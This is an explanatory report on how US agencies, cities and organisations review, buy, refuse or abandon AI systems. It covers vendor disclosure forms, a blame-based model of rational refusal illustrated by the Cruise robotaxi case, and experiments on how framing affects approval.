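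Homeland Security has since widened its Chief AI Officer's powers. Under a directive revised in September 2026, the officer can waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its list of prohibited uses, if the exception is consistent with the law and governmentwide policy. The officer must consult colleagues and record the reasons, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that the directive doesn't require independent review, public notice or an expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", he told FedScoop for its article *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. The National Archives, by contrast, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

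Agencies do not always follow the procedure, even when they accept that it applies. The Treasury's inspector general examined five high-impact systems that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was using to help select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reported that the IRS agreed to complete its assessments by November 2026. That was seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to stop using non-compliant systems.

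### How US cities buy AI, and one refusal

Public inventories record that an agency dropped a system but often omit the reason. The July inventory, for instance, lists ICE's "Hurricane Score" as retired. ICE had used the score since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely a person in immigration proceedings was to abscond. FedScoop reported no official reason for the retirement, and Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score had not helped as intended.

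Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. One employee, called Rebecca in the paper, worked in a city that required an AI review before any purchase. When she asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance, the vendor replied that this was "proprietary". City policy did not allow that answer, so Rebecca rejected the system.

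The city had decided in advance which answers it would not accept and had given Rebecca the authority to act on that decision, so she did not have to show that the system worked badly. Reviewers elsewhere could ask the same questions but had no say over the purchase, and many systems went ahead even though their vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. The account comes from one official's memory, and the researchers kept the city and the product anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the system would have been useful.

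In many cities, a system like the one Rebecca refused might never have reached a reviewer. For a large purchase, a city publishes its requirements, invites proposals, scores them and negotiates a contract. In one city, ten employees separately scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three for a live demonstration. But most AI tools came into use when employees signed up for free services, bought cheap subscriptions with a government purchasing card, accepted donated systems or joined a contract another government had already negotiated.

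Price is a poor guide to the risk of AI, but cities set spending limits so that expensive purchases, which they assumed were the riskiest, would get the most scrutiny. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed confidential government business to its vendor. Adrian, an IT director there, said his department often learned of cheap purchases only after colleagues had made them. Vendors also added AI features to software that cities already used. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uneasy about the AI notetaker, but other employees could not switch off AI features in software their city depended on.

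Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review to catch some of these tools, but their reviewers could not always tell what the evidence meant. Jennifer, who managed a privacy programme, said her department might ask a vendor for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions fit the data, but had nobody who could say which value was good enough. Reviewers also could not compare different vendors' figures, because each vendor tested its products on its own private data.

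Cities also had to sign a contract before using any paywalled system. After harms appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Rebecca refused before deployment because information was missing. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compares public cases with a survey of practitioners to find out what usually leads organisations to abandon AI. It counts a system as abandoned if an organisation stopped building or using it at any stage.

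The public cases came from a database of AI incidents and controversies to which volunteers contribute. Of its 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a response such as suspension or withdrawal. Chappidi and Singh removed 52 of these, mostly because the system had returned in some form or because no AI system was involved. In 77 of the remaining 91 cases, the organisation had already deployed the system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of them, with bias and privacy each appearing in 41. Resource constraints contributed to only four. (The counts for the other causes differ between the paper's text and its summary table. Feedback from the public and other stakeholders, for example, is a factor in 48 cases in the text and 45 in the table.)

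The survey's results were very different. Its 28 respondents, who worked in technology companies, universities, government, consulting and elsewhere, described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued although the respondent thought they should have stopped. According to the summary table, problems in development, such as poor data or weak performance, contributed to 14 of these 17 cases. Organisational problems and shortages of money, time or expertise contributed to nine each, and ethical concerns to three.

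The two sets of cases probably differ so much because of how Chappidi and Singh found them. A volunteer can add a case to the database only if someone has published something about it, so the database favours deployed systems that have harmed or angered people. A company that quietly cancels a prototype for lack of data makes no news. Neither set is a representative sample, so we don't know what share of all abandoned systems were abandoned for ethical reasons. The survey does show that organisations drop some systems for reasons that never become public.

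Most of the survey's respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to go ahead. This may be why some projects continued after the team had noticed, or should have noticed, a basic flaw. Four teams had trouble obtaining ground truth, the known correct answers used to check a model's output. One team, which was trying to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses, gave up while it was still defining the problem. Two others, one of which was trying to detect fraudulent users of cryptocurrency, stopped only after they had begun training or evaluating a model. In a formal review before development, reviewers could have asked how the team would know whether its model was right.

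The five systems that continued were meant to summarise political news, predict software bugs, manage security vulnerabilities, extract details from leases and detect outbreaks of disease. The respondents objected to technical problems, lack of resources, organisational difficulties or unfavourable feedback, and none cited an ethical concern. In the lease project, the respondent had warned that the model might invent details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". These cases show that a project can continue despite an insider's objection when nobody is responsible for ruling on it. With only five cases, each judged by one person, they cannot show how often organisations override good advice, and some of the managers may have been right to continue.

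Abandonment is often temporary. Several respondents expected their organisation to try again if it had more time or staff, and others had found it cheaper or easier to buy a product than to build one. Among the public cases, Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but later resumed work in Pittsburgh, and the recruitment company HireVue kept its screening algorithm after removing the part that analysed faces. An organisation that rejects its own prototype may therefore face much the same decision a year later about a product presented in a vendor's sales material.

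### When professionals do not use an approved system

Three of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey had attracted few users when the organisation tried them out. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, distinguish an organisation's decision to provide a tool from a professional's decision to use it. For example, a hospital can buy a diagnostic system that its doctors ignore.

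The two decisions also depend on different factors. The researchers reviewed ten earlier papers on organisational adoption. All ten discussed the quality or availability of data, five discussed governance or regulation, and four discussed savings of time or money. The researchers also interviewed 16 people, six in medicine and the rest in law, journalism and the public sector. These people talked more about their own experience, their trust in the tool, the effects on other people and the consequences for themselves, including blame for a mistake.

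One medical interviewee said that doctors are used to asking colleagues for a second opinion and discussing it. Many AI tools give a single recommendation and cannot answer questions about it. A legal interviewee had a similar complaint about scores that predict reoffending. A defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness about how the witness reached a conclusion, but has no comparable way to challenge a score. Several interviewees preferred chatbots because they could ask them follow-up questions.

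Staff attitudes can change after an organisation adopts a tool. A clinician whose hospital had given its clinicians a secure language model to try said that colleagues who had been uninterested in AI were starting to use it. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that surveying staff before a purchase may not predict how they will feel once they have the tool.

A review based only on test results will miss how staff respond to an AI system. If a screening system would find 50 more cancers a year but half the radiologists ignore its warnings, the hospital may get roughly half the benefit at the full price. The hospital would learn this from a trial on its own scans with its own staff, but not from an accuracy figure measured in the vendor's laboratory.

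### Who writes what reviewers read

Reviewers often depend on documents written by people who want the system to go ahead. The staff who plan to use a system in a federal agency may write its impact assessment, and city reviewers get much of their information from the vendor. Johnson and colleagues found that vendors often left out basic facts unless someone asked. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it might give residents false information.

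The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, tried to solve this problem with a standard form. Its AI FactSheet asks vendors 23 open-ended questions, including how they trained their system, how well it performs and when it works poorly. More than 300 public bodies have used it. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The researchers partnered with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, so they knew the form well but were not complete outsiders.

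Two of the researchers scored each form from 1 to 3 on several subjects, based on how much information it disclosed, not whether the information was true. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms received the top score. On training data, 22 forms received the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used tens of thousands of images, without saying what they showed.

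The answers about performance were no better. On 21 of the 39 forms, vendors gave no results, and on 18 of those they mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. Other vendors gave a number but did not describe the test behind it, including one that reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor had tested its system on a publicly available dataset, which would have let a buyer compare it with a rival.

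On these forms, what the vendor leaves out is a more serious problem than which of two equivalent descriptions it chooses. A reader can easily turn 90% accuracy into a 10% error rate, but can't tell from either figure which questions the vendor asked, how hard they were, or whether the wrong answers were harmless slips or false statements about who qualifies for housing.

Some vendors also answered a different question from the one they were asked. When asked about performance, one reported that its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70 to 90%. This is emphasis framing, because it draws attention to speed rather than accuracy. The time saved may matter a great deal to an overworked department, but a reviewer cannot use the figure to assess errors or bias, since a report can be written quickly and still be wrong.

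The coalition itself had made the form useful for marketing by publishing completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, where a form may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. Vendors must also complete one to join the coalition. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form, and another wanted more room to show how its product differed from the competition. On their forms, vendors promised to "revolutionize government operations" and to provide "tireless" support. Some buyers wanted a sales document too. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that she did not care how an AI system was programmed, only how it solved the problem.

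Publication also gave vendors a reason to leave things out. They feared that competitors could use public-records requests to obtain anything they told a government, and they regarded details such as their prompts and fine-tuning methods as trade secrets. Many vendors could not have answered every question even in private, because they had built their products on models from companies such as OpenAI, which had not told them what the training data contained. A vendor may therefore leave a box on the form blank to hide a weakness, to protect a secret or because it does not know the answer. A reviewer who treats every blank as a bad sign will turn away some honest vendors.

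The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete, not that its answers are accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues advised the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and advised governments to add independent audits, trials or tests of their own. They still thought the FactSheet was useful for starting a conversation. In one case, an agency told a vendor to answer as well as it could and assured it that the form was not a trap. The vendor gave an imperfect answer, and the two then improved the system together. Such exchanges require agency staff with the time and knowledge to ask follow-up questions, and many of the smaller cities in the procurement study lacked such staff.

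## Why decision-makers may refuse a system that performs better

A review group may turn down an AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the organisation's staff, even when it has complete and honest test results. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) of the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, argue that such a refusal could be rational because people who approve a system are blamed for harm it causes but get little credit for harm it prevents. They support the argument with a mathematical model and simulations rather than data on real deployment decisions.

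### Counterfactual hits and misses

The model compares each decision a person makes with AI to the one the same person would have made alone. A counterfactual miss is a bad decision made with AI that the person would have got right without it. For example, a clinician reassured by the AI's reading might overlook a cancer she would have spotted alone. A counterfactual hit is a good decision made with AI that the person would have got wrong without it.

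A system can cause many such misses and still improve the overall results. In the paper's main example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Without AI, clinicians find 145 of these cancers. With it, they find 25 more but miss 10 they would otherwise have found, for a total of 160. False alarms fall from 180 to 160.

Lehner and Yeo calculate the value of using the system to the people who decide on it as follows:

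Expected utility of use = Σ p·U + Σ p·d·CU

Each sum runs over all possible outcomes. For each outcome, p is its probability and U is its ordinary utility, meaning its value regardless of how anyone reached the decision. The chance that somebody discovers the AI's role is d, and CU is the extra credit or blame that follows. A missed cancer often leads to a clinical review, which may uncover the AI's role, while a correct diagnosis gives nobody a reason to investigate.

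### The cancer-screening example

The table applies the formula to the example. Utilities are on an arbitrary scale where a correct all-clear is worth 1 to the clinic.

| Outcome | p | U | p·U | d | CU | p·d·CU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found either way | 0.135 | 2 | 0.27 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Cancer found only with AI (hit) | 0.025 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.00125 |
| Cancer missed only with AI (miss) | 0.01 | −10 | −0.10 | 0.8 | −30 | −0.24 |
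| Cancer missed either way | 0.03 | −10 | −0.30 | – | 0 | 0 |
| False alarm either way | 0.09 | −1 | −0.09 | – | 0 | 0 |
| False alarm only with AI (miss) | 0.07 | −1 | −0.07 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.014 |
| Correct all-clear only with AI (hit) | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.0045 |
| Correct all-clear either way | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.400 | | | −0.24825 |

Without AI, the same ordinary utilities give 0.29 for cancers found, −0.55 for cancers missed, −0.18 for false alarms and 0.62 for correct all-clears, a total of 0.18. On outcomes alone, the AI more than doubles the value of screening, from 0.18 to 0.400. Including blame and credit lowers the AI's total by 0.24825 to 0.15175, so adopting it leaves the clinic about 16% worse off even though it helps patients.

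Nearly all of the loss comes from one cell, the cancer missed only with AI, which contributes −0.24. It covers 10 patients in 1,000, but the example assumes that a review uncovers the AI's role in 80% of these cases and that the clinic loses 30 points each time. Lehner and Yeo imagine that the reviewers conclude the clinician would have found the cancer alone, the clinician is reprimanded for deferring to the AI, and the clinic quickly settles a malpractice claim. The clinic gets almost no credit for the 25 cancers found thanks to the AI because only 1% of them come to anyone's attention.

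The answer is sensitive to the discovery rate. If everything else stays the same, the value of using the AI is 0.39175 − 0.3d, where d is now the chance of discovering the AI's role in a missed cancer, and this equals the unaided value of 0.18 when d is about 0.71. At d = 0.7 the AI is barely ahead, with 0.18175, and at d = 0.5 it is well ahead, with 0.24175. The clinic could also break even by publicising its successes, if it documented about 24% of the cancers found only with AI instead of 1%.

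### How the clinic uses the system

Lehner and Yeo also simulated several ways of using the same AI. In one, clinicians accepted the AI's answer whenever it was confident, which was in about 65% of cases, and handled the rest alone. Patients gained most when the AI and the clinicians often disagreed, because this approach tended to select whichever answer was right. But frequent disagreement also produced more counterfactual misses, so these conditions were the worst for the clinic.

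The clinic did much better when clinicians accepted only the AI's confident findings of cancer and never let it clear a patient. Blame almost disappeared, and patients kept most of the benefit (0.066 on the model's scale, down from 0.078 under the previous arrangement). Giving clinicians the AI's explanations in the remaining cases improved diagnoses further but brought back some of the blame, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can lead a clinician to abandon the right one.

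In another simulated arrangement, clinicians read every scan first and consulted the AI only when unsure. Both the clinic and its patients gained, but this simulation also assumed that a missed cancer would bring half the usual blame, and it left out the cost of the clinicians' extra work.

How an organisation introduces a system also affects which errors people can discover. Suppose a parole board replaces its algorithm for predicting reoffending with a more accurate one. When someone released under the new algorithm commits a serious crime, a journalist can check whether the old one would have advised against release, but nobody can identify the crimes that the new algorithm prevented by keeping people in prison. If the board runs both algorithms side by side, people can discover the old one's mistakes too.

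### The Cruise robotaxi case

Lehner and Yeo's main real-world case is Cruise, a self-driving taxi company owned mostly by General Motors. In September 2023 Cruise published evidence that its cars crashed far less often than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. About a week later, on 2 October, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

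After a Cruise driverless car dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road everywhere, and GM gave up on robotaxis about a year later. In Lehner and Yeo's reading, this one failure outweighed a considerable net benefit because a human driver would not have dragged the pedestrian.

The technical evidence supports them on that last point. In January 2024, Cruise (2024) sent California's utilities regulator a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided her either. But an alert driver would have noticed the impact and stopped to check, so the dragging was a counterfactual miss, though the first impact probably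 was not.

Lehner and Yeo leave out how Cruise dealt with its regulators. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) gave four legal grounds for the suspension, including that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. At the briefings, Cruise staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video and waited for questions. They didn't mention the dragging, even though a poor internet connection probably kept state and federal regulators from seeing it clearly. City officials, who saw the video without interruption that afternoon, noticed the car moving again and asked about it.

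Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators, though it did not interview them. According to Cruise's summary, it still called the suspension the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound".

Cruise also left the dragging out of two written crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), although it sent the agency the full video on 3 October. It later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty, as NHTSA announced. In November 2024 the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient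 finding.

California's other grounds included the safety of the cars. Cruise's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which triggered a pullover instead of an emergency stop. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to correct the fault. A human driver's lapse affects one car, but other Cruise cars could have repeated this mistake in similar circumstances. Regulators therefore had a reason to stop the fleet until Cruise fixed the software, even if the fleet's average record was good.

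Cruise's safety record was less certain than Lehner and Yeo imply, though they concede that some may dispute the statistics. They cite a 94% reduction in crashes for which the taxi was at fault. PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* gives this as Cruise's own estimate, along with 65% fewer collisions overall. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, university researchers had measured about 65 crashes per million miles among human ride-hail drivers but had not estimated who was responsible, so Cruise assumed that these drivers were mainly responsible for half of the crashes. Lehner and Yeo also mention the absence of deaths, but this shows little, because human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles and Cruise had driven only a few million.

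When GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, it cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the accident (GM, 2024). The suspension may have made both problems worse. Even so, the case is weak evidence that a single counterfactual miss can end a safe and otherwise healthy programme, because Cruise's own disclosures and a correctable software fault contributed to the outcome.

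### Problems with the model

Lehner and Yeo chose the numbers in the cancer example for illustration and acknowledge that the result depends on them. Some of the penalties may also overlap, because the ordinary utility of a missed cancer (−10) and the extra −30 both reflect the risk of malpractice claims. If the extra penalty were 26 instead of 30, the clinic would do slightly better with the AI.

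The model also includes no penalty for a clinic that refuses the AI. Without the AI, clinicians miss 25 cancers per 1,000 patients that they would have found with it. Refusal would lose its advantage if patients learned of the miss and blamed the clinic in just 4% of those cases, with the same 30-point penalty each time. Such blame seems unlikely while few clinics use AI, but it becomes more likely as AI screening becomes normal practice.

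Other omissions make adoption look too attractive. Once a clinician has seen the AI's answer, reviewers can only guess what she would have decided alone. Hindsight can make a missed tumour look obvious. In an American malpractice case that did not involve AI, the plaintiff won more than $800,000 even though the defence's experts argued that the cancer was visible only to someone who already knew where it was.

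Reviewers could therefore wrongly blame the AI for some of the 30 cancers per 1,000 that clinicians would miss either way. If they did so for one in ten of these cancers, at the same penalty, the clinic would lose another 0.09.

Lehner and Yeo describe an AI's explanations as a possible "cover story" for a clinician accused of deferring to it, but the clinician may deserve the blame. Clinicians have a duty to make their own judgement, and a patient can reasonably object if a clinician gave it up, even if the AI is right more often. The Cruise regulators were likewise enforcing a duty to report crashes fully. Organisations should reduce this kind of blame by meeting the duty. But if the duty itself harms patients, as Lehner and Yeo think medical ethics may do here, there is a case for changing it. They suggest making the clinician responsible for a sound decision process, whether or not she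 makes the final decision.

### Omission bias

People may also judge the two kinds of missed cancer differently even when they know about both. Omission bias is the tendency to prefer harm caused by failing to act over equal or lesser harm caused by acting. Approving a new system is an action, while withholding it usually leaves things as they were. A review group may therefore expect more blame for 10 cancers missed because of the AI than for 25 missed because the group refused the AI.

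In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave 57 students stories that compared harmful acts with harmful omissions, keeping the person's intention and the outcome the same. In one, a tennis player knows that a salad dressing will make his opponent ill, and either recommends it or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Many participants judged the harmful acts more immoral than the matching omissions, often saying that an omission does not cause the outcome.

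The paper offers several explanations. Loss aversion could be one, if people take the result of doing nothing as their reference point. Harm from an omission also tends to have another obvious cause, and it would have happened even if the person who failed to act had been absent. These last two points apply to a hospital that withholds a screening system. When a radiologist misses a cancer, the radiologist is the obvious cause, and the miss would have happened even if the review group had never met.

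Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans. Each person saw only one version of each story, so nobody could compare the action with the omission. Participants still rated the harmful action as more immoral and the actor as more responsible, by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a moderate difference. But they expected slightly more regret after a harmful omission, which counts against the common view that people avoid acting because they expect to regret harmful actions more. The entry for *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* in FORRT's database of replications lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

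Critics have questioned how general omission bias is, partly because much of the early evidence came from decisions about vaccination. Vaccination may be the closest parallel to AI screening, since a vaccine can harm a few people while protecting many more. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, found the bias again with methods meant to answer the critics, but some participants preferred harm caused by action. Participants also seemed to care mainly about whether someone had directly caused the harm. If so, a hospital might face less blame for a system that advises a radiologist than for one that clears patients by itself.

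None of these experiments tested AI or a formal review. John also wanted his opponent to fall ill, whereas a hospital does not want to miss cancers. Omission bias is therefore a plausible reason for the unequal blame in the model, but nobody has shown that it makes hospitals refuse AI. The bias could later favour keeping the AI, because switching it off becomes the action once a hospital relies on it every day.

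### Refusal under any wording

Describing a system as "95% accurate" or "wrong in 5% of cases" does not change the probabilities, utilities or discovery rates in the model. A clinic like the one in the example would be better off refusing the system under either description. It would therefore show no framing effect, although its refusal would mean 15 fewer correct cancer diagnoses per 1,000. An observer who saw only the negative description and the refusal might wrongly blame the wording.

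Volunteers in an experiment usually face no malpractice claim or public inquiry, so they may approve a system that a real clinic would refuse, whichever description they read. Wording is more likely to affect the choice when the options are nearly equal. At a discovery rate of 0.7, adopting and refusing differ by less than 0.002 on the model's scale, and no clinic could estimate its risk of blame that precisely. When the expected blame is much greater than the benefit to the clinic, a more favourable description should make little difference. The clinic would have more reason to reconsider if it could use the AI only as a second opinion, or if clinicians no longer risked a reprimand for relying on it sensibly.

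## Experiments that reword the description of an AI system

Fear of blame can lead an organisation to refuse an AI system regardless of how it is described. To isolate the effect of the description, researchers describe the same system in different words to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers. Two experiments published in 2025 come closest to the choice reviewers face. In one, people with management experience rated how likely they were to release a system that broke their company's rules. In the other, participants chose which of three systems an organisation should use. Both experiments used invented systems and paid online participants, so no one faced the consequences of a bad choice.

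### A verdict or a score

Domin and Klawitter (2025), in *The Impact of AI Risk Scores on Business Managers' Ethical Decision-Making*, recruited 1,100 adults with business management experience. Each played a manager at a company that builds AI systems and decided whether a client could use a new one. One group read that the company's technology team had found "too much ethical risk" in the system, and that company rules barred such systems. The other group read that the system had a risk score of 25%, and that the rules barred any system scoring above 20%.

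Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to allow the system. The mean was 4.65 without the score and 3.87 with it. Both means are below the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so both groups leaned towards withholding the system, although Domin and Klawitter describe them as somewhat likely to deploy it.

Dividing the gap by the typical spread of the answers gives a standardised effect, which can be compared across experiments that used different scales. The standard deviations were 2.73 and 2.62, so the effect is 0.78 / 2.67, or about 0.29, which is fairly small. The 95% interval is roughly 0.16 to 0.42. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the group without the score would be more willing to deploy than a random person from the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

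The published group sizes look wrong. The results table lists 360 people without the score and 594 with it, which are also the numbers of women and men in the sample. Random assignment normally produces groups of similar size, and the paper's test statistic fits groups of similar size better. The standardised effect is about 0.29 whether the groups are the published sizes or similar in size.

Domin and Klawitter excluded 145 people who failed a check on whether they had noticed the key information, and analysed the other 955. In the first scenario, only the group with the score was given such a check. This could have exaggerated the effect, because careless participants often answer near the middle of a scale, so removing them from only one group would lower that group's mean.

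There is little sign that this happened. In a second scenario, participants read about a system for screening university, job or benefits applications, or one with no stated use. Only participants who were told a use had to confirm that they had noticed it. Those three groups ended up with 238, 218 and 221 people, compared with 277 in the group with no stated use. If all four groups began with about 275 people, nearly all the exclusions came from those three. Each of the three included people from both halves of the first experiment, so the exclusions probably affected both halves. The paper doesn't give the counts needed to confirm this.

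Both versions of the first scenario said that the company had already invested considerable time and money in the system and that the client could expect significant benefits. People often treat money already spent as a reason to release a product, though it is a poor one. Because both groups read this information, it cannot explain the gap between them by itself. It may have widened the gap if participants gave in to the pressure more easily after reading a vague verdict than after reading a number. Domin and Klawitter did not test a version without these sunk costs, so their result applies to managers who already have a reason to release the system.

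### What the number adds

The two descriptions give managers different information. "Too much ethical risk" could mean a trivial breach of the rules or an enormous one, while 25% against a limit of 20% shows how far the system is over the limit. Managers can also infer from the number that somebody measured the risk by a set method, whereas the verdict might be one engineer's opinion. A manager who responds differently to the two descriptions may simply be using this extra information.

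A pure test of framing would keep the information the same and change only the wording. For example, one group could read that the system has a risk score of 25% when the maximum allowed is 20%, and the other that it has a safety score of 75% when the minimum allowed is 80%.

People became stricter when they learned that the system was only five points over the limit, though such a small gap could have made them more lenient. Domin and Klawitter attribute this to a number leaving less room for interpretation. A manager under pressure to approve the system can decide that "too much" is a matter of opinion, but can't easily argue that 25 is below 20.

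The reasons participants gave support this only weakly. Of the 137 people who saw neither a score in the first scenario nor a stated use in the second, 47% said the risk was "close enough" to the company's limit, compared with 25% of the other 818. But those 818 included people who had not seen a score in the first scenario, and everyone had seen one in the second scenario before answering. The six reasons they could choose from also lacked an obvious one for withholding, such as the breach of company rules, so someone who had firmly refused the system had to pick a reason that didn't fit.

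In the second scenario, every system scored 25% against the same limit. Mean willingness to deploy ranged from 3.34 for the benefits system to 3.79 for the university one, a spread that chance could explain. Participants then answered again after learning what the ethical concern was. For the system with no stated use, the mean fell from 3.72 to 2.70 when the concern was human rights and fairness, but only to 3.49 when it was transparency. The drop for human rights and fairness is larger than the gap between the verdict and the score. Because the same people answered all these questions, this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups would give, but it suggests that the kind of risk can matter at least as much as whether the risk is expressed as a number.

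Domin worked at IBM, and a technology ethics laboratory run by IBM and the University of Notre Dame supported the study. Domin and Klawitter recommend that companies invest in tools that produce risk scores. The experiment can't show that real scores would improve decisions, because the invented score was assumed to be correct. If a faulty tool gave a dangerous system a risk score of 15%, managers' trust in scores would make them more likely to approve it. Domin and Klawitter acknowledge that the accuracy of scores matters more because managers rely on them.

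### Accuracy or error rate

Hunsicker and colleagues used truly equivalent descriptions. Their 468 participants, about two-thirds of them from the United Kingdom, chose between three systems already on the market. System A was right in 75% of cases, and users could fully understand how it reached its answers. System B was right in 85% of cases and partly transparent. System C was right in 95% of cases and not transparent. Some participants saw these accuracy rates, while others saw the same systems described by their error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%.

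The researchers also varied what the system was for: assessing patients' risk of an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit applications or choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme. Some participants read that they alone were responsible for the choice and would have to justify it, while others read that their choice would only contribute to the final decision.

Hunsicker and colleagues expected the error wording to push people towards System C, because they thought mentioning errors would make people keener to avoid losses. Each row of the table gives the first group's odds of preferring a more accurate but less transparent system, divided by the second group's odds. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

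| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy wording, relative to error wording | 0.81 | 0.58 to 1.14 |
| Accountable, relative to not accountable | 1.45 | 1.04 to 2.03 |
| Hiring, relative to medicine | 0.53 | 0.33 to 0.86 |
| Credit scoring, relative to medicine | 0.53 | 0.33 to 0.86 |
| Criminal justice, relative to medicine | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.96 |

The effect of wording went in the predicted direction but was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.226). The coefficients imply that, among people choosing a medical system without having to justify their choice, 41% would pick System C after reading error rates and 36% after reading accuracy rates. For a hiring system described by its error rate, the figure is 27%. The field of use made a bigger difference than the wording, perhaps because people see medical errors as more serious or doubt that they could follow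 a medical explanation.

Wording could still affect the choice. The interval goes down to 0.58, or about 0.30 standard deviations by a standard conversion, which is as large as the effect in Domin and Klawitter's experiment. The interval also includes a small effect in the opposite direction.

The effect of accountability was no longer significant when the researchers left out the 106 participants, about a fifth of the total, who misreported at the end whether the experiment had made them accountable. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted the opposite effect, that accountable people would want a system they could understand, and they decided not to interpret the finding. An instruction that so many people misremember is a poor substitute for the prospect of a reprimand or a lawsuit.

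General attitudes to technology predicted the choice better than wording did. Each extra point on a five-point scale of trust in automated systems nearly tripled the odds of preferring accuracy. (The paper gives this odds ratio as 2.15, but its coefficient implies 2.9.) People who enjoy exploring how technology works tended to prefer transparency. Participants answered the attitude questions after choosing, so the choice may have influenced their answers.

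Wording did affect what participants thought of the system they had chosen. On five-point scales, those who had read accuracy rates rated its competence 0.17 points higher (about 0.28 standard deviations), after adjustment for which system they had picked, and their trust in it 0.18 points higher (about 0.23 standard deviations). The paper gives no confidence interval for either difference, but the test statistic for trust implies one of about 0.04 to 0.32 points. Wording accounted for only about 1% of the variation in trust.

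### Why trust can change when the choice does not

This difference arises partly because each participant saw all three systems described in the same wording. Suppose a participant who reads accuracy rates would rate the systems' competence at 3.7, 3.5 and 3.4. If reading error rates instead lowers each rating by 0.17, the ratings become 3.53, 3.33 and 3.23, and the order stays the same. Wording would be more likely to change the order if one vendor reported its accuracy and another its errors.

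Hunsicker and colleagues also required participants to choose one of the three systems to deploy, with no option to withhold them all. Their result therefore leaves open whether a hospital would refuse a system described as "wrong in 5% of cases" that it would have accepted as "95% accurate". The error wording in this example would lead a review group to turn down the third system if the group approved only systems that it rated at 3.3 or above.

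Even with that option, a small change in opinion would often leave the decision unchanged. If everyone's opinion of a system falls by 0.28 standard deviations, only people who were just above their personal cut-off for approval change their decision. That is about 11% of people if half would have approved the system before the fall, and about 5% if 93% would have. An experiment that measures trust on a scale can detect the fall among all its participants, while one that records approvals can detect it only among those who change their decision.

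The timing of the questions may matter too. Participants rated the system after choosing it, when they no longer had to weigh it against the others. In experiments that did not concern AI, Belardinelli similarly found that Italian local public managers were more prone to framing effects when they used performance figures after the fact, for instance to evaluate a service, than when they used them beforehand.

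### Accepting an AI's advice

Several experiments have tested whether the wording of a system's description affects people's willingness to follow its recommendations. Users make that decision after an organisation has deployed the system, but the descriptions are much the same as those a reviewer would read.

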